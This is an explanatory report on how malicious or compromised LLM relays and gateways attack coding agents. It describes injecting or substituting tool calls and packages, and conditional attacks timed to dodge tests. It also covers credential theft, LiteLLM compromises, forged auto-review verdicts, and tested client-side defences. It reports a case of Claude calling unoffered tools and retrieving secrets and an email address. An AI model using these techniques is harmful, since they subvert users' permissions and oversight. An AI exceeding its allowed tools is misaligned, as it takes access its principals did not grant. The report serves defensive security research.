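| Attack | What the relay does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payload injection | Changes a tool call's arguments but keeps the tool's name and a valid format | The build command in row 8 becomes a command that runs the attacker's program |
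| Dependency-targeted injection | Replaces a software package in an install command with one the attacker has published | The agent installs a package whose name differs from the date library's by one letter |
| Conditional delivery | Behaves honestly until a chosen condition holds, then alters a tool call | The relay changes row 8 only if the agent is running commands without asking the user |
| Secret exfiltration | Copies credentials from the messages and changes nothing | The relay keeps an access key that appeared in the error text in row 5 |

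Substituting a package is harder to detect than changing a download address. The attacker's package comes from the same public catalogue as the real one, so checking the address doesn't reveal the substitution. The package can also stay on the user's computer and affect later sessions, even after the user stops using the relay.

A malicious relay can delay its attack until a condition is met, which can depend on the tool that the model calls, words in the conversation, traits of the user, the time, or the number of requests so far. If the relay waits for a set number of requests, a test that sends fewer will not trigger the attack.

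The researchers also built a relay called Mine that carries out all four attacks, and connected it to Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. They sent 1,000 requests per attack through each agent. None of the agents checked whether a response was the one the model had produced. Altered commands arrived in a valid format every time, and substituted packages did 99.6% of the time. These figures don't measure how often the agents would have carried out the attack, because a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped it.

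### What the relays did

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Carried a planted AWS credential that someone later used | 0 | 17 |
| Carried a planted wallet key that someone later used to empty the wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two relays in the second row are among the eight that injected code. One injected code only after the first few dozen requests. The other did so only when the agent appeared to be running without human approval and the project used one of two programming languages. The emptied wallet held less than $50. Fu and colleagues count 18 relays that abused credentials, apparently because they add the wallet case to the 17.

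The count of relays that injected code is a minimum for this sample. The researchers could send each relay only a limited number of requests, and a relay that injected code only under certain conditions would have looked harmless if their requests never met those conditions.

The results for the 17 are harder to interpret because a relay may forward requests to another relay, which may forward them again. Crosley repeats the paper's example of a developer who buys access from a seller on Taobao. The seller gets it from an aggregator, which sends requests through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. Each of these services can read the messages, but the developer has chosen only the first. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that any of them could have leaked the AWS credentials, and that the same doubt applies to the wallet. So the tests show that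 sending a secret through these 17 relays exposed it to someone who used it, but they don't identify the thief.

One of the 28 paid relays injected code, so paying for a relay did not guarantee honest responses. But the sample is too small to compare paid relays with free ones. Even if the sample were random, one case in 28 would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 18%. The absence of stolen-credential cases among the paid relays is also weak evidence that they are safer. If they leaked AWS keys as often as the free ones did, a sample of 28 would still contain no such case about 30% of the time.

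The sample was also not random. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source programs, sub2api and new-api. The researchers left out company gateways and invitation-only services, and they did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, a popular program for running a gateway. *The Cost of Proxies* argues that they sampled the part of the market most likely to cause trouble. That seems plausible, though nobody has measured the rest in the same way. The study therefore shows that some relays attack their customers, and that about 2% of this sample did so during the tests. It also counts relays rather than users, and one popular relay could affect more people than a hundred obscure ones.

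### How an honest relay becomes dangerous

A relay operator with no malicious intent can still send customers' messages to an attacker. Liu and colleagues ran two studies of how this can happen.

In one experiment, researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where relay operators gather. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4 and to run more than seven Codex sessions. At least one session contained several different credentials.

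Free or cheap keys attract people who resell model access. But Crosley notes that whoever holds a reused key can see the traffic sent with it in plain text, so a relay that adds such a key to its supply also exposes its customers' conversations. The researchers could not always tell whether theirs had been used by a relay operator, an unrelated person or a service further along a chain of relays.

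In the other study, the researchers set up decoy relays with weak security. They put one relay program with known flaws on 20 domains and two others with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of these were probably automated scans, so the total is weak evidence of deliberate attacks on relays.

Other relays later began to send real users' requests through the decoys, which processed about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and responses. The traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers, and the researchers found 99 different credentials in it. They say they kept only summary figures and one-way fingerprints of the data.

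The researchers could have altered a command in any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent ran tool calls without asking the user, so an attacker would not have needed to hide the change or wait for the right moment. This percentage covers only people whose requests reached the decoys, and other developers may be more careful.

These studies show that normal relays do get drawn into attacks, and that a user who has checked only the first relay would not notice. *The Cost of Proxies* also treats the studies as a measure of how likely a normal relay is to be drawn in, but they can't provide that, because nobody knows how many relays came across the leaked key or the decoys and ignored them.

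### Three defences on the user's computer

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can adopt without help from a model provider. All three run on the user's side after the response leaves the relay.

The *policy gate* checks shell commands before the agent runs them. It has one list of approved websites and another of approved packages, and it blocks any download or installation it can't match to an entry on the relevant list.

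*Anomaly screening* scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns and how random the arguments look. It has no copy of the model's original response to compare with.

The *append-only log* stores each request and response, the relay's address, and a fingerprint of the response as it arrived. Software can add entries to the log but cannot change old ones.

| Defence | Altered command | Substituted package | Conditional attack | False alarms |
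|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None, since it raises no alarms |

The researchers generated the test commands themselves, so the rates may differ in real use. They tested the gate on 1,000 harmless commands and 500 examples of each of the two attacks. All the false alarms were downloads from mirrors (copies of a download site) that were missing from the approved list. An administrator could add these mirrors to the list.

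The gate's perfect score depends on attackers not knowing about it. In a further test, it stopped no attacks when the attacker either placed the malicious program on an approved website or first put a script on the computer and later had an ordinary-looking command run it. Liu and colleagues still consider the gate the strongest defence available now, but only as a coarse filter.

Crosley also found that the paper describes the gate inconsistently, in one part as checking only websites and in another as checking packages as well. Without a list of packages, the gate would probably miss every substituted package, so anyone who copies the design needs lists of both websites and packages.

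Neither list would have caught the change to the date library in the earlier example, where the relay replaced "4.1" with "4.0" in a file edit. The gate checks shell commands, so it would not have inspected the edit. The build would then fetch a genuine, approved package from the usual catalogue, but in a version with a known flaw. A gate could catch this only if it also checked version numbers.

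The false alarms make anomaly screening hard to use for blocking. In a session with 300 ordinary tool calls, a rate of 6.7% would mean about 20 interruptions, and users would soon learn to dismiss them. When the researchers tuned the screening to a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 43.5% of the altered commands and almost none of the substituted packages. Screening is better suited to choosing which calls a person should review.

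The log can show afterwards which sessions went through a relay and which credentials the relay received, but it doesn't prevent attacks. At about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, it takes little storage. It should be kept where the relay can't access it, and the software should remove secrets before logging the requests so that they can't be stolen from the log.

Neither these defences nor signed responses would protect against a relay that only copies secrets, because the secrets have already left the computer. Xie and colleagues propose a relay whose operator cannot read the traffic. Until such relays are common, the practical course is to keep credentials out of prompts and files that the agent reads, give each credential as little access as possible, and replace any that have passed through a suspect relay.

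### The LiteLLM packages of 24 March 2026

A company that runs its own gateway avoids unknown relay operators but still has to trust the gateway's software. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Many people install it from PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software packages.

On 24 March 2026, PyPI offered two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that contained malicious code. According to Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026), the code stole credentials in several stages and installed a backdoor, which lets an attacker return later. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that it could spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines that companies use to run their services. For 1.82.7, the entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source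 software, points to the file that runs LiteLLM's gateway server as the location of the malicious code.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the malicious code. The security company Integrity360 says version 1.82.8 added a file that made the code run more aggressively. On a computer at FutureSearch, the code started copies of itself until the machine crashed. FutureSearch investigated and reported the package to PyPI.

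Integrity360 says the attackers then tried to slow the response by using a network of bots to flood the public GitHub discussion of the problem and a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned". FutureSearch recorded the bots and the closure at the time, and concluded that someone had very likely taken over the author's accounts.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC before PyPI quarantined them. Dholakia and Jaff, the project's chief executive and chief technology officer, repeat this figure in *Security Townhall Updates*. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. It also dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48, after the 40 minutes would have ended. If that time is right, LiteLLM's figure is too low. For anyone who installed the package that day, the version number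 is therefore a more reliable check than the time of installation.

LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when it built new releases. Crosley's sources say the attackers used the Trivy compromise to steal a PyPI publishing token. This fits Snyk's finding that someone seems to have uploaded the packages directly rather than through the project's normal release process on GitHub. The packages appeared under LiteLLM's own name, so the stolen token is a better explanation than dependency confusion, which is how Liu and colleagues describe the incident. In dependency confusion, an attacker tricks software into fetching the wrong package.

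The attack did not affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with everything it needs. The image used fixed versions of the packages it depended on, so it never fetched the malicious ones. LiteLLM paused new releases after the attack and later published checksums so users can check that their copy matches a version the project has audited.

The incident is much better evidence of theft than of tampering, although Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of large-scale payload injection. FutureSearch and Snyk describe stolen credentials and a backdoor. The attackers may well have been able to rewrite tool calls, but neither source reports an altered response.

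### Taking over a gateway from inside

An attacker can also take over a gateway whose software is genuine. The LiteLLM gateway was a target at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest in which researchers break into widely used products. STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* (2026) describes the development of four attacks on it, each combining several flaws. The researchers found LiteLLM promising because it handles logins, billing and routing and also processes large amounts of user input.

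In June 2026, Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* described three further flaws that together let a user with an ordinary account become an administrator and run any program on the gateway's server. Obsidian Security rated the combination 9.9 out of 10 for severity. A malicious employee could use these flaws, or an outsider with an employee's stolen login.

The researchers then used a gateway they had captured to attack Claude Code. According to The Hacker News (2026), they inserted new tool calls into the model's responses using LiteLLM's callbacks, which let administrators add their own code to the handling of requests. This was the attack that Luo and colleagues had tested, carried out through the kind of gateway that companies run for their own developers.

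An attacker who captures a gateway gets the company's provider keys as well as the messages. According to The Hacker News, some of these keys are stored as plain text, and the attacker can decrypt the ones in the database with another key. If the gateway connects agents to outside tools, the credentials for those tools are at risk too.

According to Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway*, LiteLLM had fixed the three flaws in version 1.83.14 before the details came out. Some companies were still exposed because they had recently updated to a slightly earlier version to fix a different flaw, CVE-2026-42271.

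Criminals appear to have used the other LiteLLM flaw, which let an attacker run commands through the feature that tests connections to MCP servers. Penligent reports that CISA added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. Obsidian Security's attack on Claude Code, by contrast, was a demonstration.

*InferD* (2026) describes a *honeypot*, a fake system that researchers set up to record what attackers do, which posed as a LiteLLM gateway. Attackers sent it requests that presented a malicious program as an MCP server so that the gateway would start it. The program was written to search for passwords and keys in several services that companies use to store secrets. The honeypot captured two closely related versions, and the later one added a search of Kubernetes clusters, so someone was evidently still developing it. The honeypot never ran the program, so the researchers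 don't know whether it has worked elsewhere.

This program was designed to return the stolen data inside the gateway's normal reply. A company that looks only for unusual outgoing connections would miss the theft, so *InferD* recommends monitoring the content of responses as well.

In August 2026, LiteLLM disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-84377, which Crosley examined in detail. Users of a LiteLLM gateway can include settings in their requests, but the gateway is supposed to refuse any that change where a request goes. The gateway checked for forbidden settings using a list, but the list was incomplete and the check skipped nested fields. Any user with a valid login could therefore make the gateway send a request to the user's own server with the company's provider key attached. As described, the flaw exposes keys but doesn't by itself let the user change a colleague's responses.

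LiteLLM released fixes about two weeks before it disclosed the flaw. It suggested a setting for companies that could not update immediately. But Crosley read the code of one affected version and found that this setting was already the default and left the incomplete check in place. He advises companies to install the update.

In October, a database of Python security flaws added eleven entries for LiteLLM, including this one. Most of the flaws had been public for months. Crosley found that none of the entries lists version 1.97.0 or later as affected, though two of the records are inconsistent. For CVE-2026-84377, LiteLLM's own page gives a different range from the database, and the entry for a flaw in the gateway's MCP features gives one range in its description and another in its version data. Where an untrusted person had access to a gateway while it ran an affected version, he recommends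 replacing every provider key and other secret stored on it and checking its logs for requests to unfamiliar servers.

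## Why an agent's permission settings do not bind the component

A relay that rewrites a command needs no permission to run it, because the harness already has that permission and runs the command itself. Users and companies grant permissions to a person, an agent or a declared tool. They may let an agent run certain commands without asking, or give an employee's account access to a storage service. These settings don't cover inserted components. A component that can send messages as the user, the model or a tool can do whatever that party is allowed to do.

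### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from an incident that Hardy describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Customers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, used a compiler that let them name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the operating system let it write to any file in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the one to receive the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

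The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two sources, but some programs soon needed more.

Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. They would have no capability for the billing records, so they could not direct the compiler to overwrite them.

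*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which hold other people's credentials and read untrusted text in the same context. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes this request to a second agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the second agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the caller's identity but cannot detect that a stranger's message caused the call.

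The four positions involve different deputies:

| Position | Deputy | Authority it uses | Why the usual check succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | The assistant in the browser | The user's logged-in accounts | The website receives a request from the user's own session |
| Website chatbot plugin | The plugin itself, when a visitor forges the history | The site owner's model account and the chatbot's tools | The model provider receives the owner's valid key |
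| Hook | The harness, when a hook changes a tool call's arguments | The user's files and credentials | The user has allowed the agent to use that tool |
| Relay | The harness | The user's files and credentials | A correctly formatted response arrives from the address the user chose |

A hook that runs its own commands already has the user's permissions, so it does not need a confused deputy, which is a program with more authority that can be misled into acting for it. A relay does use a deputy, which is the harness rather than the model.

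### SIDEL's tests of permission modes

In July 2026, Fu and colleagues reported tests of whether coding agents' permission settings stop a relay. Their test system, SIDEL, recorded a model's responses while an agent worked on three problems from SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software problems. It then replayed those responses through a relay that inserted one malicious tool call at a random turn. Because the other responses came from the recording, the researchers could attribute changes in the agent's behaviour to the insertion.

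The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 for each of four purposes: running malicious code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and compromising the project's software supply chain. Of these, 277 were shell commands, 74 created files and 49 edited existing ones. They tried each call once on each of the three problems, for 1,200 runs per setting.

The relay altered responses in four ways:

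- **Substitution:** the relay replaces the whole response with the malicious tool call.
- **Appending:** the relay keeps the original response and adds the malicious call at the end.
- **Polishing:** the relay inserts the call and uses a language model to rewrite the explanation to match.
- **Blending:** the relay generates a new response by mixing, token by token, a model's predictions with and without the malicious call in its context.

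Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode each had a defence success rate of 0% for every kind of alteration, meaning they denied none of the malicious calls before running them. In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in SQLFluff, a program that checks database queries. On the fourth turn, the relay inserted a command to download and run a script. The command was unrelated to the bug, but it ran without triggering a review.

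This first result is unsurprising, because the researchers used modes in which the agents run everything without asking. They then tried stricter modes, which make for a more informative test:

| Agent | Modes tested | Malicious calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Plan, accept edits, auto, bypass permissions | 0% in each |
| Codex | Auto, full access | 0% in each |
| Cursor | Auto-review, run everything | 0% in each |
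| OpenCode | Plan, build with all actions allowed | 0% in each |

Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to prepare changes without making them. Fu and colleagues explain that it enforced this through an instruction to the model. The relay's tool call did not come from the model, so the instruction had no effect on it. The modes with automatic review were vulnerable because their review requests also went through the relay. Fu and colleagues do not say whether the relay changed the reviewers' verdicts or the reviewers missed the malicious calls.

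Claude Code's manual mode was left out because it depends on human decisions, so the 0% figure does not cover a user who reads every permission prompt.

The plan mode result may also be out of date. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, Claude Code blocks edits in plan mode until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made the bypass mode available. In auto mode, Claude Code can now ask the provider's server to review actions as part of the session's model requests, including when those requests go through a gateway. The review happens beyond the gateway, but the verdict still returns through it, so a dishonest gateway could forge an approval unless Claude Code could verify where it came from.

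Changing the model made no difference to the defence rate. The researchers tested substitution on Claude Code in bypass mode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus, and again no malicious call was blocked.

The share of users' own tasks completed fell by about 0.9 percentage points with the two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with the other two, drops small enough that many people might not notice them.

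The study used only three problems and handwritten attacks, so it cannot show how often real attacks would succeed. But it is good evidence that the tested modes did not check where a tool call came from.

### Allowlists and review by a second model

Fu and colleagues then added two defences to Claude Code in bypass mode. The first extracted the website addresses and package names from a tool call and let the call run only if all of them were on an allowlist. The second was a separate model that judged the effect of the next tool call, using a summary of the task and recent calls. This model connected directly to its provider instead of through the relay.

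| Defence | Substitution blocked | Appending blocked | Polishing blocked | Blending blocked | Harmless calls among all those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41–53% |
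| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 15–20% |

The allowlist did much worse than Liu and colleagues' policy gate, but the gate's main test covered only downloads and package installations. In SIDEL, 123 of the 400 malicious calls created or edited files, and a file edit may contain no website address or package name to check.

The reviewing models did better overall, but even at their best they missed more than a third of the attacks. Claude Code never sent file edits to the reviewer, so it could not have caught the 49 malicious edits, about 12% of the total. A direct connection to a reviewer is also inconvenient for people who use a relay because they can't reach a provider themselves or can't afford its prices.

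The differences between the four kinds of alteration are hard to interpret. The allowlist applies a fixed rule to the same 400 malicious calls, so its results should hardly change from one kind to another, yet they range from 30.8% to 44.1%. Something other than the subtlety of the attack must have affected them. The last column gives the share of blocked calls that were harmless, which is not a false alarm rate. Calculating how often a defence would interrupt normal work also requires the total number of harmless calls.

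### A permitted command with a changed argument

Suppose the user in the repair example also wants the agent to copy the finished build to the company's cloud storage. The user has done this before and told the harness not to ask again before running the storage program's copy command.

1. The model writes a tool call that copies the build to the company's folder.
2. The relay changes one argument, the destination, to a folder on the same storage service that an attacker owns and has opened to uploads.
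3. The harness compares the command with the user's rule. The rule allows the copy command with any destination, so no prompt appears.
4. The command runs with the user's login. The storage service confirms the login and accepts the upload.
5. The harness records a successful upload. The relay restores the original destination in the history before the provider receives it.

Every check in this example works as designed. The command is on the list, the storage service is an approved website, and the login is genuine. But none of the checks can confirm that the model chose the destination, because the tool call contains no proof of who wrote it.

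A narrower rule that named the company's folder would have stopped this upload. But the relay could still insert an upload that the model never requested, perhaps of a build that had failed its tests, as long as it went to that folder. An allowlist can limit the damage a component does, but it permits any action on the list, whether it came from the model or the component.

Narrow rules are also difficult to write. Anthropic calls patterns that restrict a shell command's arguments "fragile". A rule that names a download program followed by a web address doesn't match if an option comes before the address or the address is in a variable. A missed match mainly causes extra prompts when the rule allows a command, but it can let the command through when the rule forbids it (a deny rule). Anthropic says a deny rule is not a security boundary around the program and covers the form of the command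 that Claude usually writes, but a relay can write it in any form.

Many users have much broader rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

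Some components can override the permission settings. Claude Code has a type of add-on called a mod. According to Anthropic, a mod can approve a tool call that one of the user's rules forbids, unless the computer has settings managed by an administrator or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. An ordinary hook can skip a permission prompt but cannot override such a rule.

### Checking the tool and its arguments

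The simplest useful check is for the client to reject calls to tools it didn't offer. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026), published by the AI company Answer.AI, shows why the model can't be relied on to call only the tools it was offered. Czapla was using an application that lets users choose which functions the model may call. Claude called a message-writing function he had not yet made available. Because the function existed in the program, the call worked and added a new note.

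He reproduced the problem with Claude Opus 4.6 by offering it a tool for reading web pages and telling it that it could also use a tool for reading secrets. Claude called the secrets tool, and the call ran once he had turned off the check in his own software. In another test, he gave a Claude model access to one GitHub function, which lists reported issues. The model called a different function and retrieved his email address.

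The models usually refused such requests, and adding an exclamation mark to one prompt changed Opus 4.6's response. This makes the problem hard to find by testing. Czapla also got Gemini and Grok models to attempt unlisted calls, though with more artificial examples.

Providers can prevent such calls by limiting the model's output to the tools on the list. OpenAI did this by default in the setup Czapla describes. When he tried Anthropic's version, preparing the rules for a single tool took about half a minute and had to be repeated whenever the tools changed. With 15 tools, preparation took a minute and responses took twice as long. These figures date from February 2026, and the speed may have improved since.

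A check in the client needs only a few lines of code and causes little delay. It also works better against a relay than a check by the provider, because the relay can add a call after the provider's check. The client would reject a call to a tool that the user had switched off, whether the model or the relay wrote it. The main inconvenience is that the client has to update its list of tool names when new tools become available during a session. Checking names would not catch changed arguments, though, and a shell tool can do almost anything under a single name.

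In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues that software should check the values in each tool call. He examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but before running a call, none checked by default whether the account, amount or web address in it was allowed.

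He demonstrated the gap in a simulated shop, using a prepared tool call that would replace the account receiving the shop's earnings with an attacker's. LangChain carried out the call, but his own control, ScopeGate, refused it because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also limits payments and denies any call that its rules don't cover. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that was given the reasons for earlier refusals. In a separate test, it allowed all ten harmless calls. Although its set of checks is short, an earlier version mistakenly accepted a payment whose amount was not a valid number.

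Mellafe Zuvic tested his own product against malicious text, not against a relay. The check should also stop a relay from substituting an account, because it runs after a response reaches the client and doesn't depend on why the call is malicious. The operator has to maintain the allowlists and must never let the model add to them. This is practical for payments to known accounts but much harder for a coding agent, which may need a new command or file at any time. Strict lists would often stop its work.

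### Narrower credentials and sandboxes

A component can't use authority that the agent acting as its deputy doesn't have. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that tool access be narrow, temporary and revocable. In the upload example, if the agent's login could write only to the company's folder, the storage service would refuse an upload to the attacker's destination. This resembles Hardy's solution because the agent gets access to one place instead of everything the user can reach.

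*DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes permissions tied to the purpose of a task. A monitor outside the model checks each upload, email or other data transfer before it happens. To constrain a relay, the monitor would have to check the response after it had left the relay. Even then, the monitor could approve an unwanted action that fitted the stated purpose.

Credentials vary in how precisely they can limit an action. Stripe's restricted keys can limit an agent to certain operations, but Mellafe Zuvic notes that they do not authorise each transaction. An agent whose key permits refunds could still send one to the wrong person. Someone also has to create and replace these narrower credentials, and an agent working overnight will stop if it needs access that nobody anticipated.

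A sandbox limits what a command can reach on the computer. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code checks permission rules inside its own program, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's file limits on shell commands and every program they start. Rewriting a command in an unusual form therefore doesn't get around the sandbox's file limits. Those limits don't apply to Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool, so that tool needs permission rules as well. Users can widen the sandbox's file access, but they can't override an administrator's ban.

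A sandbox would not stop a relay from changing the date library's version from "4.1" to "4.0", because the agent must be able to edit that file. A sandbox also makes some ordinary work harder, since a build may need to download packages or use files elsewhere on the computer. Every exception made for such work also lets an inserted component do more.

### Confirmation that shows the real action

A confirmation prompt should state the action's real effect, as with browser assistants. The survey of vulnerabilities contrasts a prompt that names an email's recipients and attachment with one that only asks whether to continue. When a relay is in use, the prompt should show the exact tool call the harness is about to run, because the explanation in the response may be false.

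Claude Code's permission prompt for a shell command shows the command and a short description of it, and both can come from the same altered response. One of Fu and colleagues' samples describes a command that steals credentials as "Audit and verify credentials". A user should therefore judge the command and its arguments rather than the description, but that requires knowing, for example, which storage folder belongs to the company.

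Anthropic's figures suggest that people often don't look closely at permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, though most of the commands are probably harmless. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

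Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a prepared environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. The study also did not test a relay that can interfere with the automatic review. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask less often and reserve confirmation for actions with serious consequences. Users seem to consider larger decisions more carefully, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Even a few prompts slow the agent down, because it has to wait for someone to answer.

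### Withholding tools from untrusted providers

In August 2026, ZAP, a program for finding security flaws in websites, introduced a setting that lets users mark each language model provider they connect to it as trusted or untrusted. ZAP sends an untrusted provider only the minimum data a feature needs and gives it no tools. A trusted provider may receive full web requests and responses, and its model can use tools to scan websites or generate reports. By default, ZAP trusts only models that run on the user's own computer.

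This is a sensible default for relays. An untrusted relay could still give the user a false answer or copy the data it receives, but ZAP would not offer it a tool to start a scan. The design depends on the program also rejecting calls to tools it did not offer, as Czapla's case shows. The user also has to judge the whole route to the model. Someone who trusts Anthropic but reaches Claude through an unknown relay should mark that connection as untrusted.

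ZAP also shows each tool call and its result in the chat, which helps the user notice an unwanted scan, though possibly only after it has started. By default, people who use a remote model have to operate the scanner themselves. They can change this, but according to ZAP's *LLM MCP Support* page, the same setting controls both extra data and tools. Someone who wants a remote model to read full web responses without starting scans has to mark the provider as trusted and then turn tools off in each chat tab.

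## What logs and outside tests can show

When an inserted component gets past an agent's permissions, investigators can't rely on the transcript alone to work out what it did, because the transcript records the messages that arrived but not who wrote them. For example, the question that Vercel's hook put into users' chats looked like it came from Claude. To find a change, an investigator needs copies of the same message from before and after it passed through the component.

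### One altered turn in three logs

Take the relay that changes "4.1" to "4.0" in row 6 of the repair and restores it when the harness sends the history back. If everyone keeps full logs, they contain these versions of row 6:

| Log | Who holds it | Row 6 as a new response | Row 6 in the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user or employer | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Relay, traffic with the harness | The relay's operator | 4.0 | 4.0 |
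| Relay, traffic with the provider | The relay's operator | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Provider | The provider, and perhaps the account holder | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Only a comparison of the harness's log with the provider's reveals the change. If the relay had not restored 4.1, the provider could have found the change on its own, because the history it received would have differed from the response it had sent. The two halves of the relay's log also differ, but the relay's operator can rewrite them.

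The user already has the harness's log, and an append-only version like the one Liu and colleagues tested would be harder to alter later. The provider's log is harder to get because the provider records each request under the account whose key the relay attached, and an unofficial reseller's customer can't access that account.

A company that runs its own gateway can check more because it controls both the harnesses and the provider account. If the provider still has the responses, the company can compare the tool calls in them with those its harnesses received. It should compare tool names and arguments rather than whole messages, since legitimate gateways also reformat messages.

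A browser extension leaves less to compare, because usually nobody keeps a copy of what the person typed before the extension changed it.

### Why a chain of relays hides the culprit

Suppose the user's relay buys access from a second relay, which buys it from a third, and only the third has an account with the provider. The provider sent 4.1 but the harness received 4.0, so one of the three relays changed it. The first can claim that it received 4.0, and the second can claim that it sent 4.1. Both relays on a connection log what passes between them, and if their logs disagree, an investigator can't tell which is false.

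*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a gateway can hide a change of route and still return a normal reply, so the reply alone can't show which route the request took. Signatures at each step could settle disputes about the route, but ordinary relays don't provide them.

### Twenty relays compared with the official models

A customer who can't get the provider's log can still send the same questions to the relay and directly to the provider, then compare the answers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026).

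The researchers found candidate relays through chatbot recommendations, community lists and web searches. Relays added after the first batch had to offer an English interface, accept a card or PayPal, and have a minimum deposit of $15 or less. Ten relays charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same, and one charged more. The sample was not random, and the researchers expanded it after a pilot with four of the cheap relays.

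For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service. The measure was the gap between the two shares of correct answers,

d = h(official) − h(relay).

They flagged a relay's version of a model if a statistical test, corrected for the number of comparisons, gave a p-value below 0.05, or if that p-value was below 0.15 and the gap was at least 20 percentage points.

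Seven of the ten cheap relays had at least one flag, compared with two of the other ten. The p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. A stricter count flagged seven cheap relays and one other (p = 0.02), but the researchers added it after the first test missed the threshold, and they warn against treating it as stronger evidence. The largest gap was at a cheap relay whose Claude Opus 5 answered 40.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official version.

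A flag means only that the answers differed, so a relay could be flagged while using the genuine model. One relay's flag disappeared when the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers. Another relay seemed to wrap each request in a coding tool's instructions, which could also affect the answers. In an early pilot, the official Opus 5 got 20 of 40 questions right, but only 6 when the prompt told it to refuse questions it couldn't answer.

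The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged both times, 19 neither time, five only the first time and two only the second. One of those two was GPT-6 Astra at a relay that charged the official price. Its accuracy was slightly above the official version's in the first test and 24.8 points below it in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This would fit a relay that sent part of its traffic to an older model.

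Some of the other changes may be noise. Three of the five lost flags came from gaps of less than nine points, and the researchers did not retest the official service against itself to see how often flags change by chance. The test also treats five answers to the same question as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The most convincing cases are the six relays that had at least one flag in both rounds.

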